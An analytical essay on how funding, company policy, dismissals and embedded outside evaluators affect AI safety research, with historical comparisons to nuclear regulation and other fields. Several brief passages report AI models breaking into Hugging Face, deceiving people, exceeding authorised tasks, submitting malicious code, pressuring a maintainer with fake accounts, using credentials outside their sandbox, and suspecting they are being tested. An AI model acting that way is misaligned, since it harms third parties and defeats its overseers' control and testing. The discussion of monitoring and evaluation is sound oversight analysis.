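Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if its competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said it would still match or exceed competitors' safety efforts and publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also said it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

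Kaplan's reason is serious. If the most cautious developer stops and the others don't, less cautious companies will build the most advanced models. But every developer could use the same reasoning to justify continuing, and it becomes more attractive to a company as its computing bills grow. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic still won't slow down alone, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

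The decision changed what Anthropic researchers' findings could lead to, though it didn't stop anyone there from studying a subject. Under the old policy, a test showing that a model had a dangerous ability could oblige the company to stop, whereas the new policy gives managers more room to weigh the result against other things. Researchers may care less about a test if its result matters less, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's researchers have changed their topics because of this.

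### What staff may publish

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One person said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. A person close to the company said DeepMind didn't block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected company time to fix them before publishing.

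The history gives reason to expect an embargo on strategic papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built its most successful product on it. After that, Google had an obvious reason to keep new methods secret. The same reasoning suggests that safety research would be less restricted when it doesn't help competitors. Google DeepMind's plan for controlling misaligned models, published the same month, is consistent with this.

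Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, had left after telling colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, and OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work. A paper on lost jobs would give a competitor no technical advantage, so if the report is accurate, OpenAI was protecting its reputation, a motive that a prediction based only on competitors would miss. The AEC had the same motive when it left its study of reactor accidents unpublished.

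Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave a milder account when he left in October 2024. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, but said OpenAI's had become too tight for the subjects he wanted to write about. He could leave and publish elsewhere, but a researcher who studies the company's unreleased models would lose access to them by leaving.

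Safety findings and trade secrets can also be hard to separate. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of trouble. Researchers call this monitorability. Some designs might make a model more capable but also let it do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. A researcher who wants to warn other companies about such a design may have to describe something her employer wants to keep secret. The NSA had a similar difficulty when it argued for secrecy about cryptography.

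### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, studied monitorability, and the third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree not to make their models harder to monitor.

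OpenAI said that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect it with METR or Hugging Face.

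In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny giving the press information about a new design that might be harder to monitor. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's rules for outside investigators while the company was still writing them, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

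Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't settle the question without its records. Even with the AEC's documents, Walker could not find out whether its commissioners had approved the cuts to Arthur Tamplin's staff. A company that holds dangerous and valuable information also needs rules about who may share it, and must sometimes enforce them.

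The dismissals could affect research whether or not they were fair. Korbak and colleagues say that the people they worked with are now afraid to speak, because staff no longer know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues are not neutral witnesses, but it is plausible that fear would silence researchers. In the 1970s Rivest stopped mailing copies of his paper on encryption after one letter with no official force. The dismissals did not suppress METR's report on the break-in, which METR had already published in late August. Better evidence will come from what OpenAI lets METR and other outsiders see, and from whether its staff keep publishing on monitorability. The subject is not forbidden, since the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has himself called monitorability "fragile".

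David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he said that the company's culture was broken. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he mainly argued that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch without leaving enough room for care, and that AI developers should be as rigorous as nuclear plants. He also argued that OpenAI's method of looking for problems in use and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

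Robinson was criticising the pace of the business, and the reports on his resignation include no claim that anyone changed his findings or forbade a topic. A fast pace can still limit research, because a team with two weeks before a launch will choose tests it can finish in that time, much as the quick way of testing heart drugs was chosen over the slow one.

### When OpenAI paid for caution

In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some training over safety concerns, which is hard to explain if the need for capital simply overrides safety. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company tested an unreleased model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of danger for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks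 on the models it was about to release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI then began monitoring its riskiest work with a system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI says it won't pass this on to customers. This is a running cost on some of its work, whereas the 20% that it promised in 2023 was a share of its computing power for research. Still, a company that pays this much to monitor its models has a good reason to fund research that makes monitoring cheaper or more reliable.

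In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Here the research influenced the funder, since a company losing more than $10 billion a quarter gave up a release because of what its own staff had found. The history would lead one to expect a promoter to delay or ignore such a result.

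OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had reasons besides caution to wait. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and regulation, and a model that ignores its instructions is a worse product. Anthropic, which had not recently had such a public incident, said in August that it saw no need to slow down. The episode suggests that a developer will accept a short delay when its tests find a definite fault that customers would also dislike. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if fixing the fault took more than a few weeks.

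### Bad news that Anthropic published about its own models

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* in October, the month it filed its prospectus, and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute published its own investigation, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, but it could have used milder language.

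Anthropic had more choice about whether to publish the results of its own tests. Ten days before its shares were listed, it released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the new model. The 39% figure reflects badly on a model Anthropic had already sold, but the improvement also advertises the new one. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested, which makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company gained less from this disclosure and could have left it out, at a time when it had good reason to please investors.

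### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments have steered research through purchases as well as grants, so the Pentagon might influence AI safety research by choosing what to buy. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then asked to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk".

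Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designation in court. In August a district court ruled largely in its favour and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September an appeals court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, and Anthropic then requested a new hearing before all of that court's judges. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

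So far the dispute is about how a customer may use a product, and there is no sign that either side has changed what Anthropic's researchers study. The Pentagon has much less power as a customer than it had over the first chipmakers, since the full $200 million is little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. But Anthropic could lose other business because of the designation. It warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide.

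The appeals court's reasoning could matter more for research than the lost contract does. Much alignment research aims to make models refuse certain requests even when a user insists. If a large customer treats a developer's control over such refusals as a danger, other developers have a reason to offer models that refuse less. That would affect which safeguards they fund research on. It would probably not reduce research on whether models follow instructions, since military customers need models that do so at least as much as civilian customers do.

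### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The argument for leaving is strongest if safety staff mainly make a company look responsible and help it sell models it would have built anyway. A company may also find it harder to recruit engineers if respected people refuse to work there. Leaving is easier than it used to be, because philanthropists expected to give much more to AI safety in 2026 than they gave in 2025.

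Researchers who leave, however, lose their access and may need their old employer's permission to examine its models. Their departure also changes the balance of opinion among those who stay. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom would advise against releasing a particular model. If 20 of those 30 resign, only 10 of the remaining 80 would object, so the share falls from 30% to 12.5%. New recruits then learn from the people who stayed. This is the selection that Holman and Bruner described, except that the researchers select themselves by deciding whether to stay.

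Insiders have sometimes made a difference that outsiders could not. The Oak Ridge scientists who doubted the AEC's cooling rules were convincing because they had done the experiments, and Jain's team could test GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside had seen it. But staying at a company does little good if it ignores the results or its staff are too frightened to report them, so the right choice may differ between companies and between jobs in the same company. The three people OpenAI dismissed asked their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and did not tell them to leave. They also asked OpenAI to write down how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

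## Which arrangements have protected research from its funders?

Safety researchers at an AI developer depend on one company for their salaries, their access to models and permission to publish. Researchers in other fields have had some protection from their funders, most simply when they could turn to a second one. The Whirlwind computer project survived the Navy's plan to cut its funding because the Air Force took over as funder. In the 1970s, cryptographers who distrusted the National Security Agency could apply to the National Science Foundation for grants.

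### Several funders at once

In its 1999 history of computing, the National Research Council concluded that federal money had supported a broad range of technical approaches because it came through a variety of agencies. In virtual reality, for example, several defence agencies paid for Ivan Sutherland's pioneering work at Harvard. General Electric and a few other companies started their own research, but soon realised that products were many years away. DARPA, the NSF and other agencies then supported university research until companies could use the results.

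Having several funders helps partly because an unusual proposal gets more than one chance. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of accepting it. If four funders decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. But the chance is still 20% if all four follow the advice of the same panel.

Having several funders protects research less if they are likely to fail together. American machine translation had this problem in 1966, when its funders relied on one panel. A second funder can make matters worse if it copies the first one's choices, as the public agency did in Holman and Bruner's simulation. The philanthropies that support AI safety research could also fail together, because many of their donors hold shares in the same few AI companies.

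The National Research Council's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on selected cases, most of them technologies that became important. The council had no similar country with a single funding agency for comparison.

### Letting applicants choose the topic

The evidence is better on what happens when a funder stops naming the technology it wants. The US Air Force gives research grants to small firms, traditionally through competitions on very specific topics. One was for a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also held "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

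In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of competition, which they call Open and Conventional. They studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these grants. Because the winners may have been better firms to begin with, they concentrated on firms just above or below the cutoff for winning. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the scores determine its rank. If a competition has money for ten awards, the firms ranked tenth and eleventh are probably about equally good, but only one gets a grant. A large difference in how such pairs do later is likely to come from the grant.

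The table gives the effect of winning an Open award. The averages in the middle column are calculated from the percentage increases that Howell and colleagues report.

| Outcome by early 2023 | Average in the sample | Effect of an Open award |
|---|---|---|
| A military contract outside the grant programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
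| At least one patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points |

A Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did raise a firm's chance of winning another grant from the same programme, while an Open award did not. The Air Force had apparently been supporting firms that became good at winning its grants but produced little that it or anyone else later bought.

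The Open competitions attracted younger firms, more often based in places like Silicon Valley, so the effect could reflect better applicants. But it did not come mainly from young or small firms, and it also appeared among firms that had applied to Conventional competitions before. Winning a Conventional award also led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think firms knew of useful technologies that the Air Force hadn't heard of, and that an Open award helped them persuade investors that a large customer was interested.

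Jason Rathje, one of the four researchers, works for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the study. The Air Force had an interest in a finding that its reform had worked. Still, a comparison around a fixed cutoff leaves researchers less room for favourable judgements than a case study would.

The larger limitation is that the Pentagon wanted these outcomes. An applicant could choose the technology but still had to guess what the Air Force would buy. Open calls seem to help a funder get more of what it wants when it doesn't know exactly how. They offer much less protection to someone who wants to study a question the funder would rather avoid.

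### Foundations and arms control

Arms control was such a question for parts of the US government, and foundations paid for much of the university research on it. In the early 1970s the Ford Foundation began to fund arms control centres at Harvard, Stanford and other universities. Its president, McGeorge Bundy, had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The MacArthur Foundation started a large programme in the mid-1980s that included fellowships for young scholars. Funding from these foundations allowed researchers to build careers studying nuclear weapons without working for the Pentagon or a weapons laboratory.

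Private money sometimes paid for research that officials did not want. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because it doubted that the United States could detect Soviet cheating. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences under which American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Their work bore directly on the administration's doubt about detection.

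At other times the government found the research useful. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, researchers at Harvard's centre published a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation, another foundation, supported the work. Ashton Carter, one of the researchers, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and within weeks Congress had approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons.

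After the Cold War ended, the foundations became less interested and moved much of their money to other subjects. MacArthur stayed longer than most but announced in 2021 that it would leave the field too. Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats the following year, so the timing of MacArthur's decision did not match the danger. The scholars had escaped dependence on the Pentagon only by depending on a few foundation boards, which had no obligation to them once a grant ended. An endowment gives better protection because it provides income indefinitely. Harvard's centre received one in 1997 from the oil businessman Robert Belfer and his family, but few other centres have.

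### Pooled money

Foundations can fund research without taking sides in a dispute between a regulator and an industry, but they may not want to do so for decades. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, instead gets about half of its core budget from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and about half from the motor industry for research on how air pollution affects health. Car makers would have distrusted studies paid for by the agency alone, and environmental groups would have distrusted studies paid for by car makers.

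Neither sponsor picks the studies. The institute's independent board, whose first chairman was the Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, appoints two committees of scientists. One chooses and oversees the research, and the other, which has no part in choosing it, reviews the results. The institute publishes its studies, including those that find nothing, together with the reviewers' comments.

The arrangement faced a difficult test in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. In 1997 the EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups demanded the studies' data, which included confidential information about participants. Harvard gave its data to the Health Effects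 Institute, which chose a new team to analyse it. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, even though those findings supported rules that would cost one of the institute's two sponsors a lot of money.

The institute is still vulnerable. Its sponsors could reduce their contributions, and it consults them about its long-term plans, so they may influence which questions it considers. Careful reanalysis also takes years, and a company facing new rules may benefit from the delay whatever the reanalysis finds.

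Pooling funders' money does little to protect research when all the funders want the same thing, because none of them has a reason to object when the research is steered toward it. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a board of scientists, as the Health Effects Institute does, and it funded plenty of respectable biology. But the companies' lawyers selected some of its projects, and its public role was to suggest that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused cancer.

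Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator would no longer depend on payment from the company it examined, but all the contributors would be developers, who may share an interest in undemanding assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that evidence for safety claims still comes from the developers or from assessors they selected. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body would resemble the Health Effects Institute more closely if the developers and a government both paid for it and neither chose the assessors.

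### Assessors inside OpenAI

An evaluator with secure funding still needs access to the models. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work in a developer's offices with access to its systems.

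OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work.

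Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, the models' written reasoning, and selected internal tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

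Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, had published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, sets out the conditions that such arrangements should meet. The left-hand column below summarises them.

| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
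|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | No payment from OpenAI; Transluce controls its report, apart from redactions |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI has appointed four |
| Publication of findings, with redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons | OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
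| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Complaints can go to a board committee; the published terms include no other protection |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access to selected models and records |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. If it had refused these terms, it would have learned nothing from the inside, and OpenAI could have invited a less demanding organisation. Transluce hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to offend the company.

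The publication rules are the ones most likely to weaken the findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI had already set out for assessors included time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend, since a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see the findings withheld from the public.

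Apollo Research, by contrast, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. All four organisations know at least some of their restrictions before they begin. This was also an aim of Directive 189, which required agencies to consider secrecy before awarding research money. Readers still won't be able to tell how serious a missing finding was.

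In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they know where problems are, as the AEC's critics found at the hearings on emergency cooling. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to more people. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

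The pilots had hardly begun by early December, so nobody knows how OpenAI will use its powers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three ways embedded evaluation could fail: evaluators may lack access, they may have too few resources, or their findings may have little influence on a developer's decisions. Better publication rules would not fix the third problem.

### Are the evaluators independent?

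The AI Evaluator Forum published its own standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Evaluators who follow it publish a conflict-of-interest policy and complete a checklist for each evaluation. Among other things, they confirm that the developer did not control them financially and disclose whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* limits funders' control over its research but still allows donations from AI developers' employees. Transluce does not accept money that would give a funder control over its publications or put a subject off limits, and it owns no shares in AI developers. It removes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluations of that developer. In 2025 it took no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic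 employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

Few research organisations publish figures as awkward as these. Transluce can handle an employee's conflict of interest by taking them off a project, but that remedy doesn't work for donations that make up a third of its revenue. The donations could also bias it in more than one direction, because many donors work for the biggest rival of the company in its first embedded assessment. The policy counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money, so the 32% would exclude a donation from someone who had left a month earlier.

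Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the 2025 paper on industry influence in technology research, thinks the problem goes beyond what any of these rules cover. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He also applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust METR's assessment materially less if it published all of its staff's potential conflicts of interest. He thinks many people would.

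People involved with the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he answers that the standard is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation. It leaves out someone who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract there or hopes to get a job there. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

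Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are more worrying than others. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company, which would be a serious conflict in any field, although Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. He complained about OpenAI when he left, so he seems unlikely to favor it, but a journal would still expect him to declare the connection so that readers could judge whether it biased him.

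Goodfire's position is the most complicated. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and it is now assessing OpenAI's models. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman accepts that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

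The evaluators' best defence is what they publish. In November METR released a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR says the report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that improves itself. It came out two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, and evaluators who mainly wanted to please Anthropic and its investors would probably have published it at another time. But one report can't rule out a milder bias like the one Lundh and colleagues found in medicine, and hardly anyone with similar access and no ties to AI money has assessed the same models for comparison.

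The Forum could easily close the loopholes by asking about the past four years and about job offers, as many journals already do. Replacing the money would be much harder, because refusing every donor with AI shares could leave evaluators with too little money to do their work. Bak-Coleman's stronger argument therefore points towards public funding or a compulsory charge on developers.

### The nuclear comparison

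Embedded evaluators would resemble the inspectors that American nuclear plants have had since the late 1970s, as Bak-Coleman points out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created when it split the AEC in 1974, stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Power companies have no say in who the inspectors are, and the commission moves them to other plants after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

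The power companies pay for most of this through fees. The law requires them to pay the commission, which pays the inspectors, so they can't withhold the money when they dislike a report. By contrast, OpenAI's assessors mostly take no money from the company for their assessments, but OpenAI approves the assessors, decides what they may see and can decline to renew the arrangement. For an evaluator, having access that the company is required to give may matter more than where the money comes from.

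Resident inspectors have missed serious problems too. The commission had kept inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years before workers there found a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid in March 2002. Acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The previous autumn, the commission's staff had wanted the reactor shut down early to check for cracks, but the commission let the owner wait until February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.
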